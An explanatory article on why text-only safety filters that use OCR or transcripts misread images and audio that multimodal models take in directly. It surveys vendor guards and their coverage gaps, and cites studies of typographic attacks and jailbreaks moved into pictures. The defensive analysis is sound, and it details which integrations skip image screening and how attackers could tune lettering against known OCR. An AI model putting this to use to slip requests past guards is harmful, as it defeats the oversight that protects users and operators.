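# When a safety filter and a multimodal AI model read the same image or sound differently

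## What does the filter read, and what does the model read?

Many AI models now accept images and sound as well as text. A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. An audio-language model takes in sound directly, without a transcript. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but this training is imperfect, so the companies that run the models usually add a separate filter, called a guard. The guard inspects the model's inputs or outputs and can block either. The target model is the one the guard protects, and it answers the user or acts on the user's behalf.

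Many guards can only judge text. They are classifiers, programs that score a passage of text for each category of harm they cover. Before such a classifier can check an image or a recording, another component, the extractor, has to turn the file into text. For images, the extractor may be optical character recognition (OCR) software, which transcribes any visible text, or a caption model, which describes the image in a sentence or two. For recordings, it is a speech recogniser, which transcribes speech. Judging an image or recording by its extracted text is called extraction-based moderation.

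The target model works from the pixels or the sound. The guard and the target model process the same upload differently, so the guard may judge different material from what the target model takes in. Any such difference is a reading gap.

### One photographed note, two paths

Suppose someone photographs a handwritten request that the developer trained the target model to refuse, then uploads the photo with the typed message "Can you help with this?" The typed message is harmless, and only the photo contains the objectionable request.

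The filter uses OCR software to find the regions of the photograph that look like writing, convert each region into characters and join the pieces into a string. The classifier scores the string, and a score above some threshold blocks the upload. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes this arrangement for the first version of GPT-4 that accepted images. With a caption model in place of OCR, the classifier might receive only "a handwritten note on a wooden table", which is accurate but leaves out what the note says. In both cases the classifier never receives the photograph, so it can't check the extractor's guess at a smudged word.

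For the target model, software resizes the photograph and cuts it into small square patches. A neural network called the vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what the patch shows. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL, a family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team, then uses a much smaller network to compress each two-by-two block of vectors into one "visual token", and each token is the same size as the vectors that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the visual tokens and the typed message together in one sequence.

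*VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for long texts that models receive as images, gives the number of visual tokens in Qwen3-VL as height times width in pixels, divided by 16 × 16 × 4. A photograph of 896 by 896 pixels is split into 3,136 patches and then reduced to 784 tokens, each covering a 32-by-32-pixel square. A line of handwriting about 32 pixels tall would occupy one or two rows of tokens, with perhaps a couple of letters per token.

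Other models divide images into tokens differently. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) describes how the number of tokens varies with the size of the image in Qwen models since Qwen2-VL. InternVL3 and Gemma-3 instead resize every image to one internal size. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) points out that in such fixed-size models, a 224-pixel image and an 896-pixel image yield the same number of tokens, and the extra detail in the larger one is lost in resizing.

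No component on this path writes out the words of the note, so a text classifier has no string to intercept. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) looked for the place where writing in a picture starts to influence the language model. The study took photographs containing signs, labels and screens, made copies with the writing painted out, and compared the models' internal activity on the two versions. Most of the difference lay along a handful of directions. Removing those directions halfway through a small Qwen3-VL model reduced its accuracy at reading text by as much as 69.6 percentage points, and some of these removals slightly improved its counting of objects. In two other model families, the sensitive layers generally came much earlier. The writing does reach the language model, but as a pattern of activity spread over many numbers.

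The guard and the model also receive a spoken request in different forms. The guard's speech recogniser produces a transcript, and the classifier scores it. An audio-language model turns the sound into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment, and an encoder condenses the chart into vectors. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that computes a new column of the chart every 10 milliseconds and produces 25 vectors per second of sound. *OmniVinci* (2025) reports the same rates, with thirty seconds of sound becoming 3,000 columns and then 750 vectors. A transcript of the same thirty seconds would contain about seventy or eighty words.

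Some voice products use a simpler design, in which a speech recogniser passes a transcript to a text-only language model. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) classes these as cascaded systems and notes that they remove tone and all other vocal cues before the language model receives the input. If the guard and a cascaded target model use the same transcript, they read the same words, though both may be wrong about what the speaker said.

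The alternative to extraction is perception-matched moderation, in which the guard takes in the same pixels or sound as the target model, or reads the target model's internal state. *OmniGuard* (2025) introduced a family of guards that accept text, images, video and audio in any combination and return a verdict, the categories of harm involved and a written explanation. The match is a matter of degree, because a guard with a different encoder or input size can read the same file differently from the target model.

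### Whose reading the guard has to match

How close the guard must come, and to whose reading, depends on the kind of abuse.

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The photographed note is an attempt at one. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that a model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an invoice or a picture in an email, and the user is usually the victim. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines the term similarly, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stresses that the instructions come from neither the user nor the AI. But NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this third-party attack "indirect" prompt injection and also recognises a direct form, which the user carries out.

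Text in an image can work as a jailbreak or prompt injection only if the target model can read it, and human eyesight is a poor guide to what the model can read. The model may pick up text that no person would notice and miss text that anyone could read. A filter against these attacks therefore has to read whatever the target model reads.

When someone posts a harmful picture or clip to a platform, the guard must read it as a person would, because the post is meant for people and there may be no target model. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,571 computer-generated scenes, such as streets or forests, in which light and shade also form a slur or a hate symbol. The annotators spotted the message at once in 1,031 of the images and found it in the other 540 after blurring or shrinking them. They were members of the research team and knew which messages to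 look for, so an ordinary viewer might do worse. The best of six moderation classifiers detected at most 24.5% of the images, and the best of nine vision-language models 10.2%. A platform guard that read these images exactly as that vision-language model does would miss almost 90% of them.

The extractor, the target model and a person may therefore each read the same input differently. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) compared people with models on 300 images in which each letter position holds two letters, one in thin outline and one in soft shading. Ten people read both texts in 96.0% of the images at 512 by 512 pixels. Six commercial models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read the outlined text nearly as well as people in most conditions. They read the shaded text in at most 1% of the images, even when the prompt explained that it was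 there and how to look for it. People on a platform would therefore see a slur in the shading, but an instruction there would probably have had no effect on any of these models at that size.

### Where the gap comes from

Reading gaps have five sources. They are worth separating because a repair for one often does nothing for the others.

The simplest mismatch occurs when the model reads a channel that the guard doesn't inspect. A guard that scores the typed message and ignores the attachment will pass the photographed note, however good its classifier is. A typographic attack, which places written words in an image to change what a model concludes or does, needs no disguise against such a guard.

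Even when an extractor runs, it may misread the input. Handwriting, slanted lines and faint ink cause accidental errors. An attacker can also cause errors deliberately, with awkward lettering or an adversarial perturbation, which is a small computed change to pixels or sound that alters a model's output. But an extraction error helps the attacker only if the target model doesn't make the same error, and some lettering that defeats OCR will also defeat the target model. In *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025), researchers altered written characters in ways that left them easy for people to read and found that the accuracy of leading vision-language models dropped sharply.

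Converting an image to text can also lose content that text cannot express or that a short text leaves out. OCR run on a hateful meme returns the printed words, and a caption model returns a description of the photograph. Neither output records the insult if it lies in putting those words on that photograph. Hateful memes are also hard for guards that process the pixels. In the tests reported in *SingGuard* (2026), they were the hardest image category for every guard, with no F1 score above 0.87 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms).

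Sound raises a similar problem, because a voice gives clues to the speaker's age and mood that a transcript omits. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child whose question calls for a different answer from an adult's, even in the same words. The loss may be smaller than it seems, since the experiments in *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) indicate that audio-language models register such cues strongly in the encoder but often fail to use them afterwards. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports much the same for the two models whose internals it examined. The omission creates a gap between what the filter reads and what the target model reads only to the extent that the model uses the missing cues.

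The guard and the target model may also receive different versions of the file. For example, the guard might get a thumbnail, to save computing time, while the target model gets the original. When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the double-lettered images to 64 by 64 pixels, the thin outlines vanished and the models' results reversed. The models now read the outlined text in none of the images and the shaded text in 93.7% to 100% of them. So even if the guard and the target were the same model, they could transcribe different sentences, each correct for the copy it received.

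Finally, the filter and the model may read the same words and judge them differently. This is a gap in judgement, not in input, but it looks the same from outside because the filter passes something that the model then acts on. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three vision-language models on 60 pairs of images, each with one safe and one unsafe image, and asked separately what the models perceived and whether the situation was safe. The models answered the perception question correctly for 48 to 51 of the pairs, but gave the right safety verdict for only 15 to 28. Of the 78 times a model judged an unsafe image safe, it had perceived the hazard correctly in 61. These were general models answering test questions, so the results may not carry over to a filter in service. Still, a sharper image or a better transcript would not have prevented errors like those 61.

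### From a gap to harm

A reading gap is an opportunity, and several more things have to happen before anyone comes to harm. For a jailbreak or a prompt injection the chance is a product of three terms:

chance of harm = P(guard misses) × P(model reads, given the miss) × P(model complies, given that it reads)

The middle term is the chance that the target model makes out the request in an input that got past the guard, which may be very different from its chance on pictures in general. For posted content, the chance that a person perceives the message replaces the last two terms.

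As a hypothetical example of how the terms combine, suppose a guard misses 5% of the harmful requests that arrive as pictures in ordinary traffic, the target model can read 90% of those the guard misses, and it complies with 20% of those it reads. Then 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.009, so 0.9% of the harmful requests do harm. An attacker who experiments until he finds a style of picture that the guard always misses raises the first term to 1, and each of his attempts then has a 0.90 × 0.20, or 18%, chance of success. If his attempts are independent, ten of them give him about an 86% chance of at least one success.

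Suppose the company then improves the guard so that its miss rate on ordinary harmful requests falls from 5% to 1%. The ordinary figure falls to 0.18%, but the attacker's stays at 18% unless the improvement happens to cover his style of picture. The average miss rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a guard works against someone who chooses inputs with the guard in mind.

The middle term can work against the attacker. If the lettering that defeats OCR is so distorted that the target model reads it only one time in ten, his 18% drops to 2%. A guard that shares the target model's perception has an advantage here, because the target model often won't be able to read the pictures that the guard can't read. But the similarity can also help the attacker. NIST warns that the failures of guards built on language models may be correlated with those of the models they monitor. If a request is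 worded so that both classify it as harmless, the guard misses it and the target model complies, which raises the last term.

Published tests seldom measure all three terms. They report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, and researchers define that aim separately for each study. Tests on a target model with no guard leave out the first term, and tests on a guard alone leave out the other two. When a complete system refuses, the refusal may come from the guard or from the target model's own training. A guardrail therefore may not cause all the refusals credited to it, and the title of *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) refers to how widely the share it does cause can vary.

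### The precedent in network security

The same difficulty arose in computer security in the 1990s. An intrusion detector is a program that watches copies of the traffic on a network and raises an alarm when it detects an attack. Traffic travels in packets, small pieces of data that the receiving computer reassembles, and the detector has to reassemble its own copies too. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) argued that this design was fundamentally flawed because a detector elsewhere on the network can only predict how the receiving computer will behave after it processes a packet. The detector may be unable to determine whether the packet will arrive, or whether the receiving computer will discard it as faulty.

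They described two ways to exploit a wrong prediction. In an insertion attack, the attacker adds packets that the detector accepts and the receiving computer throws away. A detector searching for the name of a vulnerable program then finds the name broken up by extra letters, while the receiving computer gets the name intact. In an evasion attack, the detector throws away a packet that the receiving computer accepts, and so misses its contents. Making the detector stricter about what it accepts reduces the risk of insertion but increases the risk of evasion. Both attacks have counterparts in images. An insertion adds harmless filler that OCR picks up but the target model misses, and an evasion uses a line of writing that the target model reads but OCR drops.

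Sometimes the correct reconstruction depended on which system received the message. When two fragments overlapped and their contents conflicted, Windows NT 4.0 kept the data that had arrived first, while Linux under some conditions kept the later data. A detector could not predict the reconstructed message without information about which system it was protecting.

*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* tested four commercial products. None could recognise an attack split across fragmented packets, and a skilled attacker could have eluded any of them completely. One product reassembled the fragments but did not search the result, so it raised no alarm even though it held the complete message.

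Some of these faults were ordinary bugs that were easy to fix. For the true ambiguities, Ptacek and Newsham concluded that the detector needed a second source of information about what the receiving computer had accepted. They found candidate attacks by reading one operating system's source code and noting the conditions under which it discards a packet. Nobody can do that with a vision-language model, because even its developers have no list of which marks on a photograph it will read as words.

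## What do deployed filters extract today?

The best evidence of what a commercial filter reads is its vendor's publications, mainly product manuals and system cards (the safety reports that AI companies release with new models). OpenAI's early filters checked the words in a picture or recording using text extracted from it. Several newer filters also inspect the picture itself, but their manuals list file types and connection methods for which they skip this inspection.

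### OpenAI's filters for pictures and speech

OpenAI described its 2023 OCR check as one defense against requests that users put in pictures to avoid its text filter. It used a separate check for explicit pictures, as it already did for its image generator, DALL·E.

OpenAI considered text-based search infeasible for more elaborate jailbreaks, in which users moved part of the reasoning into an image. It wrote that it had to "rely on the capability of the visual system itself". The system card doesn't explain why OCR would not help. A likely reason is that the words in such a jailbreak may not look harmful to a classifier, and some of these images used visual cues instead of words.

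Another worry was prompts whose text and picture are each harmless but together form a harmful request. OpenAI dealt with these by training the target model. To do this, OpenAI took harmful typed questions, had GPT-4 pick the two most harmful short phrases in each, and replaced those phrases with photographs from the web. OCR would find no words in most of these photographs, and the rest of the typed question would look harmless. After the training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's internal tests.

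In another internal test, OpenAI turned a set of requests that the model should refuse into screenshots. The trained model and OpenAI's refusal system together refused all of them. OpenAI gave no separate result for the OCR check, so the refusals can't be credited to OCR. It also didn't name the OCR tool or say what moderation score would lead to action. Testers also saw the target model, GPT-4V, misread text by merging neighbouring labels in a diagram and skipping characters.

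OpenAI faced the same problem with speech the next year. GPT-4o took in and produced sound with the same neural network that handled text and images, but the filter for harmful language needed a transcript. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company ran its existing text moderation model on transcripts of the user's speech and the model's reply, and blocked the reply if either transcript contained harmful language in certain high-severity categories.

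OpenAI was stricter about erotic and violent content in speech than in text, reasoning that speech may make it more evocative or harmful. But its check searched a transcript of the user's words for erotic or violent requests, and the wording of a request is weak evidence of how the reply will sound.

OpenAI's 2024 system extracted text to check for harmful words, but its other filters checked the sound itself. In testing, GPT-4o had occasionally imitated the user's voice, which a transcript would not reveal. OpenAI therefore built a classifier that analyzed the audio as the model generated it and stopped the reply if the voice was not the preset one. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct. OpenAI also built filters to detect music in the output, which a transcript would miss too.

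OpenAI's safety tests missed much the same things as its transcript filter. The company converted its existing written tests into speech with a synthetic voice, then scored a transcript of each reply. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers in 93% of the spoken tests, against 95% of the written ones. But OpenAI cautioned that synthetic speech might not represent the intonation, background noise and cross-talk of real use. Speech recognisers are most likely to make mistakes when there is noise or cross-talk, so the tests are weak evidence of how the filter performs in those conditions. Both cards describe products at launch, and OpenAI may have changed either filter since.

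### What Google's Model Armor reads

Model Armor is a guard that Google Cloud sells to companies that build applications on AI models, including models from other vendors. The application has Model Armor check each prompt before the model receives it and each reply before the user sees it. The customer sets up a template that specifies which filters run and the minimum confidence at which they report a violation.

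According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, the service launched in February 2025 and began screening text in Word, PowerPoint and Excel files in June 2025. Google added image screening on 25 June 2026 as a "preview", its label for a feature that it has not yet declared generally available, and the notes recorded no change in that status up to 28 September. In November 2026, the manual for Bifrost, a gateway that passes traffic between applications and models and can call Model Armor, still described image screening as a preview.

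Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes the filter as inspecting "visual content and text within images", evidently to catch both violent photographs and written threats. It doesn't specify how the filter reads the text. OCR might pass it to the existing text filters, a visual classifier might judge the whole picture, or Google might combine the two. One stated use is finding sensitive data in images, and Model Armor looks for card numbers elsewhere. Finding a card number in a photograph requires reading the digits, so text extraction probably plays a part, though a vision-language model could also do the job.

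As of late October 2026, Model Armor screened only JPEG, PNG and BMP images of up to 4 MB. It did not screen images embedded in files, and it did not support audio or video. It also did not decode text in Base64, a scheme that rewrites data as ordinary characters, and it screened each prompt without the earlier conversation, which the target model usually receives.

Google's two main screening methods, one for prompts and one for replies, accept one image per request, with no accompanying text. This limit comes from the request format. Google Cloud's *DataItem* reference page defines each item as either text or the bytes of a file, not both. Bifrost works around the limit by sending the text and each image in separate requests.

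In the earlier example of the photographed note, Model Armor would judge "Can you help with this?" in one request and the photograph in another. That may be enough, because the photograph contains the whole objectionable request. It would not be enough for the prompts that OpenAI built from typed questions and photographs in 2023, where neither half is harmful alone. The target model receives both halves and can combine them, but each Model Armor request contains only one.

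#### How the customer connects it

Many customers will not get image screening, because it depends on how they connect Model Armor to their application. According to Google Cloud's *Overview* of the connections, coverage is widest for applications that call Model Armor directly through its programming interface, which accepts text, documents and images. The ready-made integration with Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for workplaces, covers text and documents but not the pictures inside documents. Every other ready-made integration covers only text.

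The text-only group includes Model Armor's integrations with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, through which developers use Gemini models, and with Google's servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. The second integration matters for prompt injection because if a tool returned a picture containing planted instructions, the integration could not screen it, even though Model Armor can read images elsewhere.

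Model Armor screens images only through the direct interface, where it detects problems but doesn't block anything itself. The application that calls it has to decide what to do with the result. A customer can write the blocking code or buy a gateway such as Bifrost to do it.

Whether Model Armor can screen an image also depends on location. Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* lists twenty locations and marks image support for three: the broad "us" and "eu" groupings and "global". The individual regions within the United States and Europe have none. If an application sends an image to a regional address that doesn't support screening, Google Cloud returns a response marked as a failure. If the customer's code blocks only when Model Armor reports a violation, the target model will receive an image that Model Armor never checked.

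Customers also have to turn on image screening. Google Cloud added a choice between text, images or both to the template on 1 July 2026, and Bifrost's own image setting is off by default. Bifrost also doesn't send files or PDFs to Model Armor. If a company uses the two together, with every image setting on and a template in the "us" location, Model Armor checks a photograph of the note. If the user pastes the same photograph into a PDF, Bifrost doesn't send it to Model Armor. If the company sent the PDF through Model Armor's direct interface instead, Model Armor would screen the PDF's text but not the photograph. If the user reads the note aloud, Model Armor cannot check the recording itself.

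### Guards from other vendors

When Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a preview of image support in its safety filter, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, it told customers that they could apply their existing content filter policy to images as well as text. The AWS manual's category definitions now cover both. The sexual content category includes cartoons and drawings, the violence category includes images of weapons with intent to harm, and a category that covers bullying language also includes offensive hand gestures. OCR alone could not enforce these rules, since a hand gesture contains no text. The filter also has to process the scene, either by classifying the image directly or by having a caption model describe it first.

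Unlike Model Armor, Oracle's guard accepts text and images in the same request. Oracle's *Add Image Moderation to OCI Generative AI Guardrails* says that customers can submit an image alone or with text, and lists screenshots and images with embedded text as intended uses. The guard may still not assess text and images jointly, because software could split the request and score each part separately.

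Extraction-based moderation has remained attractive for practical reasons. In guidance from the GPT-4 Turbo period, Microsoft reported that some organisations ran OCR on images and passed the text to their in-house moderation systems before sending the images to a model. This let them keep their existing text filters and avoid paying for model calls on images the filter rejected. Microsoft noted that customers could use the text and multimodal services of Azure AI Content Safety, its own moderation product, instead of in-house filters.

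Invariant Labs, which makes guards for AI agents, gives the most explicit account of an extractor. Its OCR function runs Tesseract, an open-source OCR program, and returns the text it finds in each image. The customer then runs a text check on the result, such as a prompt injection detector.

What a filter extracts from video also depends on timing. Sightengine's *OCR for Images and Videos* describes a commercial service that reads a video one frame at a time, at an interval the customer sets, and returns the text of each frame separately. If it reads one frame every two seconds, it could easily miss words that stay on the screen for half a second. If a sentence appears one word at a time, the service would return it in pieces, and a filter that scored each piece alone could miss its meaning. A target model that samples the video at other moments might see different words. Sightengine also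 offers a version that combines OCR and moderation in one step, but this version still judges the picture by its text.

The table compares the filters whose reading method or limits can be stated with some precision.

| Filter | What it reads | How it reads it | Stated or built-in limits | Date or version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, OpenAI | Typed text, writing in images, explicit images | Moderation scores on typed and OCR text; separate detection of explicit images | OpenAI considered text-based search infeasible for jailbreaks placed in images | September 2023 |
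| GPT-4o voice, OpenAI | Speech from the user and the model | Text moderation of transcripts; sound classifiers for unapproved voices and music | The transcript check cannot judge tone; the voice check may cut off too many non-English conversations | August 2024 |
| Model Armor, direct interface, Google Cloud | Text, documents, images | Text filters; inspection of "visual content and text within images" | No audio, video, encoded text or images inside files; one image per request, without text, through the two main methods | October 2026 |
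| Model Armor, ready-made integrations, Google Cloud | Text, plus documents in Gemini Enterprise | Text filters | No images | After June 2026 |
| OCI Generative AI Guardrails, Oracle | Text and images, alone or together | Content moderation that covers images with embedded text | Listed image formats are JPEG, PNG and WebP | Guardrails version 1.1.0 |
| OCR function, Invariant Labs | Writing in images | Tesseract, followed by a text check | Returns text only | Current manual |
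| OCR service, Sightengine | Writing in images and video frames | OCR on each image or sampled frame | Does not read frames between samples | Current manual |

### What disclosure gives customers and attackers

A vendor that names its extractor helps both customers and attackers. Anyone can run Tesseract, for example, on their own computer. A customer can run it on a thousand ordinary uploads and compare its output with what the target model reads. An attacker can try different styles of lettering until Tesseract returns nothing, without sending the guard a single suspicious request. If the vendor keeps the extractor secret, the attacker has to experiment on the live service, where the vendor might notice. Secrecy protects less if many guards use the same few OCR programs, because a picture that defeats one guard may well defeat the others.

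Customers who don't know which extractor a guard uses have to measure the reading gap by testing the guard from outside. Google Cloud advises its customers to test their settings on a representative set of good and bad prompts and replies. For images, the test set needs to go through the same connection as real traffic and include pictures in the forms users send. A company that tested Model Armor only on standalone JPEG files could get an excellent score and still have no protection against the same pictures in a slide deck.

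## What happens when a harmful request moves from the typed prompt into a picture?

Several of the connections described above pass only typed text to the guard. An attacker's gain from moving a request into a picture depends on how the target model handles writing in images. Such writing has strongly influenced image models since at least 2021.

### Why a written label can outweigh the object

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studies CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text but doesn't write answers. One network turns the image into a vector, and another does the same for each candidate caption, such as "a photo of an apple". CLIP picks the caption whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the image's. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes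 the best-known result, in which CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because the picture included a handwritten note with the word "iPod".

OpenAI's research summary, *Multimodal neurons*, called these "typographic attacks" and traced them to individual units that respond to a concept in any form. One unit responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs, so dollar signs can make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI noted that such an attack needs "no more technology than pen and paper".

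CLIP's ability to read seems to have been a by-product of its training. Goh and colleagues credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with noticing it first. OpenAI had trained the two networks on 400 million captioned images from the web, rewarding them when an image's vector was close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions. Web captions often repeat words that are visible in the image, as when the caption of a book cover gives the title. Recognising the letters is then an easy way to find the right caption, and the training rewards it as much as recognising the object.

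*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) measured how often captions repeat the writing in their images. A text-recognition model found writing in 54.6% of nearly two billion images from LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the paired image, or about 30% when the researchers allowed for misread letters. Painting out the writing lowered CLIP's average match score from 0.336 to 0.297, whereas painting out areas chosen without regard to the writing lowered it only to 0.326. New CLIP models trained on captions that repeated the writing in their images became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability at other image tasks. This is good evidence that such captions cause CLIP to rely on writing in images.

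Relying on the writing in an image usually works, since a tin labelled "tomatoes" normally contains tomatoes, but it fails when someone chooses the label to mislead the model. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) reports that the accuracy of 99 vision-language models fell by an average of 26 percentage points when the SCAM benchmark tested them on photographs with misleading handwritten labels.

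A model's ability to recognize objects can be partly separated from its ability to read text in images. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, identified the attention heads in CLIP that carry typographic information. Attention heads are small components that pass information between parts of the image. Suppressing these heads improved object classification under attack by up to 46.9% and reduced general accuracy by at most 1%. This method suits a system that only has to name objects, but it would be a poor choice for an assistant whose users send it invoices and screenshots to read.

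In a vision-language model, the encoder passes its output to a language model trained to follow instructions. Text in a picture can therefore serve as a request, as well as mislabel an object. Early attacks such as FigStep put forbidden requests into images to get around the target model's safety training.

### The same request, typed and pictured

*0%, 45%, or 99%*, published by Haoyu Zhang and colleagues in August 2026, is the cleanest test of how moving a request into a picture affects a text-only guard. The researchers sent each of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, in two ways. In the typed condition, the request was the user's message and there was no image. In the pictured condition, they printed the same words as plain text on a blank canvas, and the typed message was a fixed, harmless sentence directing the model to the image. They didn't disguise the requests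 in either condition, so clever wording or odd lettering can't explain why a guard missed one.

The paper *0%, 45%, or 99%* tested two text-only guards, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, and one guard that also accepts images, GuardReasoner-VL. As a control, it repeated the test with 100 ordinary harmless requests and 100 harmless requests chosen because they look harmful. The table gives the paper's main results, with the figure for typed requests first and the figure for pictured requests second. Attack success rate is the share of requests that drew a reply an AI judge classed as harmful.

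| Guard | Harmful requests blocked, of 100 | Ordinary harmless requests blocked, of 100 | Attack success rate, Pixtral-12B | Attack success rate, InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45% / 60% | 5% / 8% |
| WildGuard, text only | 100 / 0 | 13 / 0 | 0% / 59% | 0% / 7% |
| Llama Guard 3, text only | 81 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 9% / 61% | 5% / 9% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, text and images | 99 / 99 | 14 / 11 | 1% / 2% | 0% / 0% |

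The text-only guards blocked none of the 300 pictured requests, harmful or harmless, including the 100 selected to look harmful. If they had been reading the pictures badly, they would have blocked at least a few by mistake, so the content of the pictures had no influence on the verdict. The same guards did distinguish between typed requests, with WildGuard blocking 87 more harmful requests than ordinary harmless ones and Llama Guard 3 blocking 80 more.

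The zeros were also inevitable, because the test software removed the image before calling a text-only guard. Every pictured request came with the same typed sentence, so the guard judged that one harmless sentence each time. The experiment also measured how often harmful replies resulted. Without a guard, Pixtral-12B, a vision-language model, refused only 14 of the 100 typed requests and gave harmful replies to 60% of the pictured ones. That figure was 59% with WildGuard and 61% with Llama Guard 3, so neither gave meaningful protection, while GuardReasoner-VL reduced it to 2%.

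Customers who use Model Armor's text-only integrations are in much the same position. The results are less informative about guards that run OCR first, and the researchers make no claim about those. Plain text on a blank canvas is about the easiest input for OCR, so a guard with an OCR step might well have caught most of these requests.

GuardReasoner-VL can read requests in pictures, but it also blocks some harmless ones. It blocked 11 of the 100 ordinary harmless requests when they arrived as pictures, and 81 of the 100 harmless ones that looked harmful. When the requests were typed, it blocked 14 and 76, and WildGuard blocked 13 and 78, so the false alarms come from how these guards judge requests and have little to do with images. Still, a company that switched to GuardReasoner-VL from a guard that can't read pictures would start blocking about one in nine ordinary harmless requests sent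 as pictures.

Giving a guard the image doesn't guarantee better blocking either. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards for robots and similar agents, with and without the agent's camera image. When Llama Guard 3 received the image as well as the text, the share of attacks that got past it while the agent was interpreting its surroundings rose from 40.00% to 54.46%. At the planning stage, false alarms fell from 21.67% to 11.71%, which suggests that the image made the guard less likely to flag anything, harmful or not. In that benchmark, the image mostly made attacks harder to detect, whereas in the test with pictured requests, the request appeared only in the image.

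### Whose refusal was it?

A system may still be safe when its guard cannot see images. The guard WildGuard let all 100 pictured requests through to InternVL3-8B, but the model gave harmful replies to only 7% of them because of its own safety training.

A company that measured only total refusals could easily miss that its guard wasn't catching pictured requests. With InternVL3-8B, the system with GuardReasoner-VL refused 100 of 100 pictured requests, and the system with a text-only guard refused 91. GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of the 100 refusals in its system, but all 91 in the other system came from InternVL3-8B itself. If the company later switched to a model like Pixtral-12B, only the system with GuardReasoner-VL would stay safe.

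The researchers could separate the two kinds of refusal because a guard that blocks a request sends a fixed message in place of the model's reply, and the model never receives the request. No request can therefore count both as a block and as a refusal by the model. They counted blocks by looking for the exact message, and had another AI model judge which of the remaining replies were refusals. The guard's share is then:

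guard's share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals)

The 45% in the study's title comes from a typed attack that disguised the harmful request as a programming exercise. WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 such requests, and InternVL3-8B refused 34 of those that got through, so WildGuard accounted for 28 of the 62 requests stopped, or 45%. With another disguise and with Pixtral-12B, its share was between 41% and 44%. When the requests were in pictures, WildGuard blocked none, so its share was 0%.

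Even that 45% overstates what the guard achieved, because it counts refusals, and some refusals prevent no harm. Without a guard, InternVL3-8B gave harmful replies to 57% of the disguised requests. With WildGuard, that fell to 48%. WildGuard blocked 28 requests, but the harmful share fell by only 9 points, which is too small to rule out chance in a sample of 100. Many of the blocked requests would probably have failed anyway. The model's own refusals didn't always prevent harm either, since 13 of the 34 went on to give harmful content.

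### How a test can flatter the guard

The third figure in the title, 99%, comes from the evaluator's choice of which text to give the guard. A test record for a disguised attack often contains both the plain harmful request and the disguised version an attacker would send. In real use, the guard receives only the disguised version.

The researchers then removed the disguise for WildGuard by giving it the plain request, while still sending the disguised one to the target model. WildGuard blocked 98 of 100 requests. The model refused about one more, so the guard's share of the stopped requests became 98/(98 + 1), or 99%. Attack success fell to 1%, from between 25% and 48% when the same guard had to judge what the attacker sent.

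The size of the distortion depends on what a defence does with the text. ECSO, which has the target model caption the image and then answer again from the caption, appeared to cut attack success by 63 points in one test, but with the disguised text the cut was 3 points and not statistically significant. SemanticSmooth, which rewrites the prompt several times and takes a vote among the replies, gained nothing from the plain request because its rewrites always start from what the attacker sent. The order was the same in two collections of the data, with the largest distortion for the guard and none for SemanticSmooth.

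Careful researchers could make this mistake without noticing. *0%, 45%, or 99%* examined the published code of four other test programs and one widely used benchmark for jailbreaks in images. The benchmark stores the plain request next to the text that the attacker sends, without labeling which is which. The audit found no published result that the mistake had inflated, so how often it has happened is unknown.

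A test of a guard that depends on OCR can go wrong in the same way. The test set usually contains the original wording of every pictured request, and a tester may give the classifier that wording instead of the OCR output. This assumes that the OCR software made no errors, which is one of the things the test should check.

### The same prompts in seven languages

The experiments with guards used English requests. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) tested how putting requests in pictures affects the target model's own refusals in other languages. They took three sets of 140 harmful prompts from a public collection and machine-translated them into Czech, German, Spanish, French, Slovenian and Valencian. In June 2025 they sent each prompt to three models, once as typed text and once as an image of a single line of black text on a white background, with no typed message. They added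 no guard, though the companies hosting the models may have had their own filters.

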